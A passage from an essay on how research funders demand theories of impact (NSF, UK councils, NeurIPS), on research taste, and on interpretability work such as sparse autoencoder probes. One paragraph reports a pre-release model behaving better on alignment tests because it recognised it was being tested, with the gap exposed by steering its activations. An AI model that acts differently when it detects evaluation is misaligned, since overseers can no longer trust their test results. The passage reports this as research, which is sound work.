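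NSF made the change partly for political reasons. *Advice on Addressing the Broader Impacts Criterion*, a guide for applicants, explains that NSF wanted scientists to help it make the case for funding basic research. Applicants explain a project to expert peers under Intellectual Merit and to "non-expert (but purse string holding) members of society" under Broader Impacts. Longview asks for a legible theory of change for much the same reason.

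Many applicants gave the new broader impacts criterion little attention at first. In the early 2000s, NSF warned in a notice headed *Broader Impacts Must Be Addressed in Project Summary and Project Description* that it had begun returning proposals without review if they didn't address the two criteria separately. This ensured that every proposal included a statement, but not that applicants had thought hard about it.

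In a 2007 law, Congress required NSF to report on the criterion, including whether researchers had met the goals in their proposals (U.S. Code, 2009). The America COMPETES Reauthorization Act of 2010 then listed eight goals for the criterion (U.S. Code). Two were economic competitiveness and national security. A researcher could serve any of the other six without discovering anything useful. They concerned the scientific workforce, participation by women and minorities, partnerships with industry, school teaching, undergraduate teaching and public scientific literacy.

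NSF's governing board was revising the criteria at the same time. Its first draft in 2011 included a list of national goals, but many scientists objected, and the final version left applicants free to choose their own. Richards's *Merit Review Under Review* described the revision as an attempt to address the "murky notion" of broader impacts. Reviewers now had to ask the same questions about both criteria, including how applicants would know if they had succeeded. The revised text also made researchers accountable to NSF for carrying out the activities they described.

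### Who can judge a benefit to society

Barry Bozeman and Craig Boardman argued in *Broad Impacts and Narrow Perspectives* (2009) that deciding which social benefits to pay for is a job for public policy, and that NSF had avoided that responsibility by handing it to scientists and peer reviewers with no special knowledge of it. An expert on polymers can tell whether an experiment will work, but may know little about how to run a school programme or which industries need help.

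The philosopher J. Britt Holbrook, who has written about the criterion since 2005, is more sympathetic. He has argued that a loosely worded criterion can protect scientists' freedom because it lets them decide what good their work should do, and that if they refuse, politicians are likely to decide for them. Weinberg gave physicists a similar warning in the 1960s.

Loose wording also leaves people unsure what to look for. In a survey of NSF staff summarized by the National Science Board (2025), which governs NSF, 61% of respondents gave more weight to Intellectual Merit, 5% gave more weight to Broader Impacts and 34% weighed the two equally. While 96% thought it was clear how to assess Intellectual Merit, only 53% thought so about Broader Impacts, 28 years after NSF introduced it. Only about 200 people answered each question, according to slides from the National Science Board (2026). Because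 the survey covered only NSF staff, it doesn't show how outside reviewers weigh the criteria, but NSF's *Broader Impacts Focus Group Interview Protocol* says that reviewers and applicants are also unclear about Broader Impacts.

Reviewers of alignment proposals should find impact easier to judge, since they know which risk they care about and usually work on it themselves. But they may have strong opinions about how AI will develop, and mark down any theory of impact that conflicts with those opinions.

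### What applicants promised

Melanie Roberts, in *Realizing Societal Benefit from Academic Research* (2009), read summaries of recently funded NSF projects to test whether researchers who wrote about benefits to society also planned to help bring them about. Researchers discussed possible benefits in 43% of the summaries, but those who did were no more likely than the others to propose telling potential users about their results.

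This is fairly strong evidence that researchers can claim an impact without having a plan to achieve it. It isn't conclusive, because the summaries are short and researchers may have described their plans only in the full proposal. But telling users is one of the easiest steps toward impact to plan for, and claiming a benefit made no difference to whether researchers mentioned this step.

Later studies looked at which activities applicants proposed. Nalini Nadkarni and Amy Stasch (2013) found that applicants in ecosystem research mostly offered teaching and training, much of which universities do anyway. Julia Kamenetzky (2013) compared biology, engineering and the physical sciences, and found that applicants' promises varied by field. An engineer can point to a product more easily than an astronomer can. A funder who weighted such statements heavily would therefore favour some fields over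 others, even if everyone wrote honestly.

Much less is known about whether researchers kept their promises. Grant holders report on their own activities and have little reason to draw attention to failures, such as a workshop that nobody attended. Congress asked about this in 2007, and in 2026 the Board's slides still included a recommendation for "consistent metrics to evaluate, track, and report outcomes".

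The statements also take time. *Comments of the American Institute of Biological Sciences* (2026) puts the number of NSF proposals at more than 43,000 a year and quotes NSF's estimate that each takes an average of 120 hours, which the institute thinks is too low. If applicants spent a tenth of those 120 hours on Broader Impacts, the total would be about 516,000 hours a year, or almost 300 years of full-time work. Most of these proposals fail, so much of the promised outreach never happens.

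### The rule after 2025

In 2017, Congress shortened the list of goals to seven, adding public health and welfare. Expanding participation by women and underrepresented groups became the seventh goal. In April 2025, under a new administration, NSF's *Updates on priorities* (2025) told applicants to put the first six goals first. They could still pursue the seventh, but only through activities open to all Americans, a condition that applied to both existing and new grants. NSF also terminated grants that no longer matched its priorities, including grants on diversity and on misinformation, and refused to hear appeals.

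Critics worry that impact demands give funders too much power, and this case is a clear example. A researcher who had designed an outreach programme around the seventh goal was following the law. The programme had to change after an election because the funder read the same law differently.

The Board finished its review of the criteria in December 2025 and recommended keeping both but renaming Broader Impacts "Societal Benefits". This was the first review since 2011, according to Seger (2026) in *Washington Update*. *Merit Review* (2025), a blog post about the study, argues that scientists can no longer simply say "trust us, good things will happen".

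In June 2026 NSF published draft grant rules that followed a proposal from the White House budget office. *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now* (van Deelen, 2026) explains that the proposal would give political appointees the power to approve grants and let agencies end them whenever priorities changed. AIBS pointed out that the damage would go beyond blocked grants, because researchers who expect a political test "adjust what they propose". NSF received more than 3,000 comments and dropped the alignment with the White House proposal. It took further comments on the revised draft until 27 November, according to FASEB's *Comments of the Federation of American Societies for Experimental Biology* (2026).

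The older rules therefore still applied in late November 2026, and reviewers still judged proposals on Intellectual Merit and Broader Impacts. The new rules are unlikely to change that soon. AIBS found both criteria in the draft, and the UC Office of the President's *University of California System Comments on Draft NSF Guidance on Financial Assistance* (2026) notes that federal law requires NSF to use them. NSF's *MPS Mathematical Sciences Research Programs (MPS MathSci)* confirms that they apply even to pure mathematics. A pure mathematician seeking NSF funding would therefore have to write a Broader Impacts statement, though it could be about teaching.

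NSF's leadership seems to have mixed feelings about the broader impacts requirement. *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science* (Stone, September 2026) describes plans to let scientists follow their own curiosity "without regard to practical application or ancillary objectives". Training and outreach might be considered ancillary objectives, and Stone, who was performing the director's duties, plans to give training its own programmes. But unless Congress changes the law, these scientists will still have to write about broader impacts.

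### Pathways to Impact

Britain's research councils introduced a similar requirement in 2009. Applicants had to include a statement of up to two pages, called Pathways to Impact, on who might benefit from the research and what the team would do to help them benefit. The councils said they didn't expect applicants to predict the eventual impact. Applicants could ask for money for the activities they described, such as meetings with companies or patients. From 2011, the councils could delay the start of a grant until the applicant had produced an acceptable statement.

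UK Research and Innovation, which had taken over the councils, dropped the requirement in March 2020. It said that thinking about impact had become a normal part of planning research, so applicants could cover it in the main proposal. The government also wanted to reduce paperwork. The statements may have worked, or they may never have been much use. Because the change applied to all the councils, no group was still writing statements to compare with.

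For *Artifice or Integrity in the Marketization of Research Impact?* (2017), Jennifer Chubb and Richard Watermeyer interviewed 50 senior academics about writing impact statements. The academics worked at two research-intensive universities, one in Britain and one in Australia, where funders also asked about benefits. Many described the statements as exaggerated or invented. One said they wouldn't believe such a statement themselves, but it would help them get the money. Some felt bad about this, but thought they had little choice if everyone else was doing it.

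The interviews can't show how common exaggeration is, since 50 people at two universities aren't a representative sample, and Chubb and Watermeyer didn't check the statements against what happened later. Some interviewees disliked the idea of judging research by its impact, which gave them a reason to call it a charade. But people don't usually admit that applicants mislead funders unless they have done it or seen it done.

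Studies of the language in grant applications also support this. Neil Millar and colleagues (2022) found that promotional adjectives became much more common between 1985 and 2020 in about 900,000 summaries of successful NIH applications. Hao Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Promotional Language and the Adoption of Innovative Ideas in Science*, found that proposals with more promotional words were more likely to win funding. Those proposals also tended to be more innovative, so some applicants may have sounded excited because they had a good idea.

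Exaggeration is hard to stop once reviewers expect it. Suppose reviewers assume that applicants claim twice what their work is worth, so they halve every claim. One applicant has a project worth 6 and honestly claims 6, which the reviewers read as 3. Another has a project worth 4 and claims 8, which the reviewers read as 4. The worse project wins, and the honest applicant learns to exaggerate next time. Reviewers can avoid this only if they have a way to check the claims.

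### Impact case studies

Britain also tried collecting evidence of impact after the research was done. The Research Excellence Framework (REF) periodically grades university departments, and the government uses the grades to distribute core research funding. Since 2014, each department has had to submit case studies of research that has already had an effect outside universities. These case studies counted for 20% of the grade in 2014 and 25% in 2021. Each one describes the research and its effect, and lists sources that can confirm the effect, such as a company or a government department.

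A claim about past impact is easier to check than a prediction. If a university says that a hospital changed its treatment because of a particular trial, an assessor can ask the hospital. Researchers also didn't need to have foreseen the impact, since the 2014 exercise accepted research up to about 20 years old. Brock could have submitted his work on the heat-resistant bacterium without having thought of PCR.

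The requirement also applied to whole departments rather than to each researcher. In 2014 a department of 50 researchers needed only six case studies, so most of its members could do work that never had an impact. An alignment funder who asks every applicant for a convincing theory of impact is stricter.

King's College London and Digital Science (2015) analysed more than 6,600 of the 2014 case studies and counted 3,709 different routes from a field of research to a type of impact. If most routes are rare, a reviewer will seldom have seen the one a new project will take. This supports the critics' case, because reviewers tend to trust stories they recognise. But the count depends partly on how finely the analysts divided fields and impacts.

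Universities choose their best examples for case studies, so the collection leaves out failures, just as Flexner's list of discoveries did. Even a case study that describes events accurately can give one team too much credit, since the hospital might have changed its treatment anyway. Bella Reichard and colleagues (2020) compared high-scoring with low-scoring case studies and found that the high-scoring ones made causal connections more explicit and were easier to read. The high-scoring ones may have had better evidence to present, but universities noticed that good writing might raise their scores. RAND Europe estimated that universities spent £55 million preparing the impact part of the 2014 exercise, typically £7,500 for each case study.

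For alignment, the biggest difficulty is time. A funder can check within a year or two whether an AI company has adopted a monitoring technique. It can't collect evidence that the technique prevented a catastrophe, partly because the catastrophe might not have happened even without the technique, and partly because by the time the outcome is known, it may be too late to fund something else. Evidence gathered afterwards can therefore replace predictions about the early steps in an impact story, but not the prediction that the work will help prevent a catastrophe.

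### One year of statements at NeurIPS

In 2020 NeurIPS required every paper to include a statement about its ethical aspects and future effects on society, good and bad. The statement didn't count towards the page limit, and authors could say the question didn't apply to them. Reviewers could flag ethical problems with the research but were not supposed to reject a paper for a poor statement.

Priyanka Nanayakkara, Jessica Hullman and Nicholas Diakopoulos read a random sample of 300 impact statements for *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021). The statements covered bias, privacy, jobs and the environment, among other topics, and differed a lot in how specific they were. Some described how the method could hurt a particular group of people, while others focused on technical benefits such as greater efficiency and gave little detail about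 who would gain or lose.

Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues (2022), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all the 2020 NeurIPS papers. They found that authors were more willing to discuss benefits than harms, and that engagement varied between subject areas and types of institution. The researchers blamed the conference's rules as much as the authors, because NeurIPS had given little guidance on what made a good statement and authors gained nothing by writing one.

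NeurIPS replaced the statement with a checklist in 2021. In the 2025 version, authors say whether the paper discusses possible positive and negative effects on society, and give a short justification. They may answer "no" or "not applicable". The organisers accept in their guidelines that much research is foundational and not tied to any application, but they tell authors to point out any direct path to harmful uses. They reject a paper without review if the checklist is missing.

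ICML, another leading machine learning conference, went back to requiring a statement and gave authors a sentence they could copy, stating that their work could have many effects on society but that none needs highlighting. Many papers now contain that sentence word for word.

Incentives may explain why the NeurIPS statements differ from British ones. British applicants were competing for money and described large benefits. NeurIPS authors had almost nothing to win or lose, and many wrote something brief or vague. If so, a research lead who asks for an impact story without attaching consequences should worry more about boilerplate, while a funder should worry more about invented benefits. The comparison is rough, though, since machine learning researchers may also be less used to writing about society than British academics were.

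### What the requirements achieved

Defenders can say that some of the promised activities did happen, and that many wouldn't have without the rules. NSF and the British councils paid for outreach that researchers would otherwise have had to run in their spare time and without funding. The 2010 law let researchers use part of a grant to evaluate this work, and told NSF to ask for evidence that universities would support it. A later law, set out in the U.S. Code's *Broader impacts* section, told NSF to fund training in how to do the work well. ASTC, an association of science centres and museums, thinks the real problem is that NSF has never treated the criterion as equal to Intellectual Merit, and suggests scoring it separately. ASTC's members run outreach programmes and would benefit if NSF took the criterion more seriously, but the staff survey supports its description of the problem.

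There is also some evidence that statements can change the research. Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Society Review*, describe a trial at Stanford University, where an institute held back grants for AI research until applicants had written about their project's risks to society and discussed them with a panel. In the first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. Of the researchers who answered a survey, 58% said that the process had influenced the design of their project. These were self-reports to colleagues who had designed the process, and the influence may have been small. But unlike most NeurIPS authors, these researchers had a panel to discuss their statements with.

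Readers can learn something even from poor impact statements. Without NSF's requirement that researchers write about benefits, Roberts could not have found out that they weren't planning to contact users. Because every author had to answer, Ashurst and colleagues could see in which parts of machine learning researchers avoided talking about harm. If alignment researchers wrote down their theories of impact, outsiders could also see how many projects depend on the same doubtful step, such as a company agreeing to use an expensive safeguard.

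How much of this applies to alignment depends on what a statement has to contain. NSF's criterion rarely requires researchers to explain why their topic is worth studying. According to the agency's *Broader Impacts* page, the benefits may come from the research itself, from activities directly related to it, or from activities that complement it. Someone studying embedded agency could therefore meet the criterion by teaching an undergraduate course. So pure mathematics' survival through almost 30 years of Broader Impacts doesn't show that theoretical alignment research would survive a strict impact requirement.

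The pressure to exaggerate carries over to alignment more easily, because it needs only an applicant who wants money and a reviewer who can't check the claim. It may even be worse in alignment. NSF could call a school to find out whether a teachers' workshop took place, but a reviewer has no similar way to check a claim that a theorem will help control AI systems far more capable than any human.

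## Research taste that cannot be put into words

Some critics of impact demands worry about researchers who have good reasons for choosing a project but can't put them into words. If research taste works like this, a funder who insists on stated reasons may favour researchers who are good at explaining their choices over those who choose better projects.

### Polanyi's tacit knowledge

The idea that research taste cannot be put into words comes mostly from Michael Polanyi. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), he used the example of riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side, and for a given lean, halving the speed requires a curve four times as sharp. Hardly any cyclists know this rule, and learning it wouldn't help a beginner. Explaining a skill can even interfere with it. Polanyi noted that a pianist who starts watching their own fingers may get confused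 and have to stop.

Michael Polanyi used the term "tacit knowledge" for knowledge that cannot be put into words. His best-known summary of it, from *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), is "we can know more than we can tell" (quoted in infed's *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge*). In *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (1966), he applied the idea to the start of a research project, arguing that "no rules can account for the way a good idea is found".

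Simpson (2026) writes in *Tacit Knowing in Plato's Meno* that Polanyi's most striking example of tacit knowing was a scientist seeing a problem worth pursuing. This raises a puzzle from Plato. If you know what you're looking for, you don't need to look, and if you don't know, you won't recognise it when you find it. Polanyi answered that scientists can sense that scattered facts fit together before they know how. In a passage quoted by Mars Hill Audio, he describes them as guided by a "gradient of deepening coherence".

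If Polanyi is right, a researcher who applies for money at the start of a project may have only this sense to go on, and the reviewers may not share it. In another passage, quoted in *more Meno*, Polanyi says a problem is original if nobody else can see what the researcher sees in it.

Polanyi also says that a problem is good only if the researcher's sense of it is true. But a false hunch can feel the same as a true one, and an outsider can't easily tell them apart. The scientists he describes sense that facts fit together, not that the result will be useful. Someone could have an excellent sense for hidden structure in neural networks without knowing whether finding it would make AI safer.

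Requiring a theory of impact does not necessarily select against research taste. If researchers who explain their projects well choose projects about as well as everyone else, a funder who picks the best-written theories of impact does no worse than one who picks at random. The requirement does harm if the researchers with the best taste tend to explain their choices poorly, or if the funder is ignoring a better way to find them.

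### Three accounts from alignment

In 2023 Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on the theory of alignment, published a dialogue based on conversations he often has with newcomers. The newcomer shows him a video of an octopus swirling strangely and enjoys guessing why it does so, but has stopped thinking about animal behaviour in order to learn machine learning. Benson-Tilsen doesn't object to learning machine learning, but he worries that people who make every thought serve a goal lose the habit of playing with ideas, which helps them learn what is worth thinking about. He says people sometimes have to let their minds wander "without requiring a legible justification".

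Sacrificing a two-year surfing holiday because alignment is urgent seems sane to him, but he is alarmed when someone stops thinking about a question they are curious about because they can't see how it helps alignment. He adds that people who must justify everything by its consequences have to either drop such questions or lie about why they are pursuing them.

Several readers said this matched their own experience. One said that most of what made them useful as an alignment researcher came from about six months of following what was fun, and that two years of "duty" had since worn down their productivity. Another described automatically checking whether each new idea served the goal, which led them to discard nearly all their ideas and distort the rest until they sounded useful.

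This is weak evidence, since people who agree with an essay are more likely to write in about it, and nobody can list the discoveries that the abandoned questions would have led to. One reader also objected that the essay took its examples of play mostly from mathematics and physics, which this community already admires. But if Benson-Tilsen is right, even the mildest demand, that researchers keep in mind a story about their work's impact, can do harm. Researchers also impose this demand on themselves, so a funder who removed the impact question from its application form might not change much.

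Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, wrote in 2025 that research taste is real but not mystical, and that people mostly learn it from examples, much as a neural network does. He counts any judgement call in research as taste, including which odd result to follow up and when to give up. A researcher may find out within hours or days whether an experiment was well designed, but it can take months to find out whether the idea behind a project was good. Taste in choosing projects therefore develops slowly, and taste from other fields often transfers badly.

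Nanda tells beginners they can develop research taste faster by learning from a mentor's judgement. Before asking which experiment to run, they should predict the mentor's answer, and if they get it wrong, repeat the mentor's reasoning in their own words until they understand it. This suggests he thinks mentors can explain at least some of their taste. But the method also trains people to agree with their mentor, so if the mentor is wrong about which problems matter, they will learn the same mistake.

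He also warns that researchers usually become confident long before their intuitions become accurate. He thinks his own hunches have a decent hit rate but gives no figures.

Jack Lindsey's five-person team at Anthropic relies on curiosity more than Nanda's team recommends. As Nanda's team describes it, Lindsey's group starts with an interesting question or a strange behaviour and tries things until it understands what is happening. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not much help along the way, and is wary of focusing on them too much.

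One of the group's successes came in 2025, when Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The model's rate of bad behaviour on the company's existing alignment tests had fallen to 0%, largely because the model had become better at noticing when it was being tested. Lindsey's team found a pattern in the model's activations that was associated with noticing a test, and when they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%.

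Nanda's team cites this work as an example both of Lindsey's exploratory style and of how a focused project should go, with a clear goal and a measurable result. Both descriptions seem fair. Lindsey's group may have explored freely, but Anthropic had a model to check before release, which made it fairly obvious what would be useful. Nanda's team thinks Lindsey's group has good reasons to relax the usual limits on curiosity, and that many other researchers don't.

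### When to trust a hunch

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing that people's intuitions mislead them, while Gary Klein studied fire commanders whose intuitions were excellent. In 2009 the two psychologists tried to work out where they disagreed and found that they mostly agreed. Their paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, sets two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The situation must contain reliable cues to what will happen, and the expert must have had enough practice, with good feedback, to learn them.

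Nurses in intensive care units for newborns meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood test came back positive, but couldn't say how they knew. Researchers questioned them closely about particular babies and identified various cues they had used. Some of these had never appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. In a follow-up study, researchers confirmed the cues with nurses at a second hospital, then created a programme to teach them to new nurses.

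A hospital that ignored the nurses until they could give reasons would have put babies at risk, so Polanyi's followers can cite this case. But the nurses could explain what they knew once interviewers asked about specific cases rather than for a general theory. A funder might likewise learn more by asking why an applicant dropped one experiment and pursued another than by asking for a theory of change.

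As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. The training school's results showed that his assessments were almost worthless, yet he stayed just as sure about each new candidate. Kahneman and Klein conclude that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy.

In some fields, practice doesn't improve judgment. Philip Tetlock collected long-term political forecasts from experts for years and found that they were no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers. Large historical developments seem to be too complex to predict. A full theory of impact, from today's experiment to an averted catastrophe, is also a long-term forecast, so Tetlock's result is as much a problem for written theories as for hunches.

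Alignment research involves several kinds of judgement, and they meet the two conditions to very different degrees.

| Judgement | When researchers find out | What they find out |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an experiment can separate two explanations | Hours to days | Whether the design worked |
| Whether a probe catches lies that colleagues trained into a model | Days to weeks | Whether it works on lies of that kind in today's models |
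| Whether a research direction was worth taking | Months to years | Mostly what other researchers think of it |
| Whether a method will control AI far more capable than people | Once such AI exists | Whether it worked, perhaps too late |

The first two look like good conditions for learning, but researchers get less practice than chess masters, who need about 10,000 hours to reach that level. A researcher who finishes three projects a year sees only 30 outcomes in a decade.

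A further problem with the third judgement is that experts can influence the feedback they receive. Kahneman and Klein mention an early twentieth-century doctor who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he infected them and made his predictions come true. Something similar could happen when a famous researcher calls a direction promising. Students and funders could follow, and their papers could cite one another, making the direction look important whether or not it makes AI safer.

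Even real experts are often good at only part of their job. Auditors, for example, may judge accounts well but be much worse at spotting fraud. Mathematicians are on one list of professions with real expertise, which is encouraging for agent foundations, although checking a proof doesn't show whether the theorem matters for AI. Personnel selectors and college admissions officers are on the list of professions that perform poorly, which is a reason for funders to doubt that they can recognise talent in an interview.

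### Can researchers predict results?

A direct test of taste is to ask researchers to predict how a study will turn out. In *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018), Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope asked academics to forecast how 15 incentives would affect the effort people put into a simple task. The average of the academics' forecasts was very accurate, and beat 96% of the individual forecasts. Academics with more citations or a higher rank were no more accurate than the rest. Academics as a group were more accurate than non-experts, but no better at ordering the incentives by their effect, which is closer to what a funder has to do.

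AI research may be harder to predict. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2025) described pairs of research ideas to specialists in natural language processing and asked which idea in each pair would score better on standard tests. The specialists were right 48.9% of the time on ideas in their own field, no better than chance. An AI system built for the task was right 64.4% of the time. The descriptions therefore contained useful cues that the specialists either hadn't learned or didn't use.

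Nobody can check predictions about alignment in the same way, because the outcomes that matter haven't happened yet. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, instead measured how much researchers agree with each other. They asked ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, to score 135 research proposals from 1 to 5. An AI model wrote the proposals, drawing on questions behind real ones. Four researchers scored each proposal separately, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores.

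Researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better 53% of the time before the discussions and 49% afterwards. Chance would give about 50%. Agreement was clearly above chance only when a researcher reported strong confidence after a discussion. In those cases it was 68%, but this is based on just 65 comparisons.

Even if these researchers have good taste, their tastes differ. These figures compare researchers from different discussion pairs, so they don't show whether partners who explained their reasons to each other ended up closer to agreement. Baig and colleagues examined the recorded discussions to see why people disagreed. In 23% of cases they had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and in 21% they gave different weights to importance, novelty and the chance of success. In another 17%, someone had misread the proposal.

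The experiment may make safety researchers look like worse judges of research than they are. They sometimes judged work outside their speciality, and proposals from a single AI model may be more alike than proposals from people. Agreement also doesn't measure accuracy, since one reviewer could be right while the others are wrong. But a beginner who learns taste by predicting a mentor's answers, as Nanda suggests, might learn something quite different with another mentor.

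### What TasteVal measured

*TastyBench*, an earlier attempt to measure research taste in language models, distinguishes strategic taste (choosing which problem to work on) from tactical taste (choosing how to work on it). *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) is a careful test of tactical taste.

The test consisted of eight problems in AI development, such as choosing which text to train a model on, each with a score to improve. The person or AI model being tested described experiments in words, and a separate AI agent wrote the code, ran the experiments and reported the results, so programming skill had little effect on the outcome. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one powerful chip.

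Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, including people who had recently worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and had at least two attempt each problem. They compared models with the best human attempt at each problem. If that attempt needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score and a model needed 20, the model was twice as efficient. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts. The margin of error is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because there were few problems, one of which Opus 5.5 refused to do.

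So people can measure at least some taste without asking anyone to justify it. Participants chose experiments without having to explain why, and the score showed whether they had chosen well. Some of the skill was also easy to describe afterwards. The strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. One of the leading models rarely repeated an experiment to check the result.

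TasteVal measures how efficiently someone pursues a goal that someone else has set. Jaffe and Sherburn count choosing problems as part of taste but say they didn't test it. Theories of impact are mostly about which problem to choose, so the results don't show whether researchers can choose good goals without explaining them.

The problems also gave quick, clean feedback, which suits intuition well, whereas much of alignment research has no score. In a variant of four problems, two older Claude models couldn't see their scores and didn't know exactly how the scoring worked. Their efficiency fell by roughly half, though with so few problems the drop could be due to chance.

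The test didn't reward much originality, either. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model check 540 of the AI models' final submissions against the published literature, and none contained a truly new component, nor did any of the human experts' submissions. Polanyi was interested in scientists who see problems that nobody else can see, and TasteVal's participants had no reason to look for such problems.

### Prestige and track records

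Critics suspect that "taste" is partly a polite word for status. If a well-known researcher can get money by saying that a project feels promising, while a newcomer has to write out every step, the funder is treating reputation as evidence. A newcomer rejected on grounds of taste also gets no reason that they could show to be wrong. One longtime critic of mechanistic interpretability blames the field's long dominance partly on a "genius worship culture" in AI safety.

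Evidence from other fields gives this suspicion some support. Kahneman and Klein describe baseball scouts who had plenty of chances to learn which players would succeed, but paid too much attention to how players looked. The NIH reviewers who favoured scientists close to them may have thought they were recognising quality.

Taste can also be knowledge of what insiders like. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*, trained language models on journals' decisions about which management papers to publish. The models judged new research pitches better than human experts did. This is good evidence that editors' choices follow patterns nobody has managed to write down. But the measure of quality was based on journals' standards, so the models may have learned what is fashionable in management research as well as what is good.

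Defenders of taste reply that researchers don't need to explain their judgement if they can show that it has worked. A track record is also harder to fake than an explanation. Kahneman and Klein give the defenders some support, since they advise judging an expert by their history of learning in a predictable environment, not by how sure they sound.

It takes a lot of projects to tell skill from luck, though. Suppose one researcher in ten has good taste, and that 40% of their projects succeed, compared with 20% of everyone else's. After ten projects, 62% of the researchers with good taste will have at least four successes, but so will 12% of the others. Because there are nine times as many of the others, only about 36% of the researchers with at least four successes have good taste. Among researchers with at least 20 successes in 50 projects, about 99% do.

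Someone who tests an idea every two weeks can build up a record of 50 tested ideas in about two years. Theoretical alignment researchers often can't build a record that long because each of their projects takes a year. Funders may then rely on citations and famous employers instead, which brings back the problem of prestige.

Researchers could build a record faster by writing down what they expect before each experiment, which Nanda recommends as a way to learn. After a few months, a newcomer with no publications could show a funder 50 such predictions. These would be good evidence that the newcomer understands today's models, but couldn't show whether the problem the newcomer chose will matter once AI is far more capable.

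## Interpretability as a test of impact scrutiny

Mechanistic interpretability is a useful case because critics challenged its theories of impact early, most of its researchers carried on, and some later tested whether their preferred tool was useful. Researchers did much of this work out of curiosity about what happens inside neural networks. They also hoped to make AI safer, but Google DeepMind's interpretability team says its main focus in practice was "getting closer to general deep understanding".

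Interpretability has never lacked theories of impact. In 2022 Neel Nanda published a list of about 20. In August 2023 the safety researcher Charbel-Raphaël Segerie criticised them in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. He argued that other methods would serve most of the proposed purposes better, and that too many newcomers were choosing interpretability. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had already left interpretability out of a 2021 list of open safety problems because he doubted it would work. In May 2025 he and Laura Hiscott called the search for mechanistic interpretability misguided.

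*Does Safe AI mean nothing bad can ever happen?* cites both critiques against the assumption that some theory could give people a complete understanding of any complex model. Nobody has a candidate for such a theory, and biologists haven't managed anything similar for brains after decades of work.

Segerie's arguments didn't slow interpretability research. Two months after his post, Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, which popularized a technique called the sparse autoencoder. Tens of millions of dollars went into the field, according to *The Story So Far*, a 2026 overview on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

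### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers had hoped to find neurons that each stood for one idea, but many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, the theory that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by representing each concept with a combination of neurons. In one example from *The Story So Far*, neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". A thousand neurons form 499,500 pairs, each of which could in principle represent a concept.

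A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to untangle these combinations:

1. It takes the activations from one layer of the model, usually a few thousand numbers.
2. It converts them into a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero.
3. It tries to rebuild the original numbers from that list.
4. Training rewards it for rebuilding them accurately with few non-zero entries.

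Researchers hoped that each entry in the long list would stand for a single concept, with separate entries for "cat", "chair" and "bread". Nobody knows the true list of concepts in a language model, so they couldn't check this directly. Instead, they mostly compared autoencoders by how accurately each one rebuilt the activations with a given number of non-zero entries.

Some of them already doubted this score. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, reported that when researchers replace the activations at one layer with an autoencoder's reconstruction, the model's predictions usually become about as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, broadly agreed. Nanda thought autoencoders might be useful anyway, but said the field didn't know how to evaluate them.

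### Testing the tool on a job

The DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It found designs that reconstructed activations more accurately, but nobody could say how accurate the reconstructions had to be to be useful. The team now feels it learned little in the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity* about whether the technique could make any activation readable.

In March 2025 team members including Smith and Rajamanoharan published a different kind of test. They wanted a task that someone could describe without mentioning interpretability, and chose detecting harmful requests to a chatbot. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets. Some of the harmful test prompts included unfamiliar jailbreaks, wording meant to get a model to ignore its safety training. Some harmless ones looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous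 question in capital letters.

The team thought autoencoders might have an advantage here. An ordinary linear probe uses every number in a layer, so it can pick up accidental patterns in the training data. A probe that uses only a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to do so.

The ordinary probe was nearly perfect even on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe that used a single autoencoder entry couldn't fit the training data. One that used about 20 entries did well on familiar kinds of prompt but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, and adapting the autoencoder to chat data closed only about half of the gap. A linear probe trained on the rebuilt activations also did worse than the ordinary probe, which suggests that the autoencoder had lost information needed for the task.

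Autoencoders did help Smith and colleagues notice that the harmful and harmless training prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. The team removed these differences before comparing the methods. Removing them slightly favoured the ordinary probes, which might otherwise have relied on the formatting.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a broader test on 113 datasets, including one for telling whether a headline had appeared on a newspaper's front page. They picked the best of several ordinary methods for each dataset, then added autoencoder probes to the options and picked again. Adding the probes gave no advantage, even when training data was scarce, unbalanced, mislabelled or unlike the test data. Newer autoencoders, which rebuilt activations better, did not do significantly better on the tasks.

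*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes promising results for autoencoders that disappeared once the researchers found a stronger method to compare them with. The researchers had wanted autoencoders to win, but in one setting the win rate of autoencoder probes fell from 19.6% to 8.7% after they improved the competing method.

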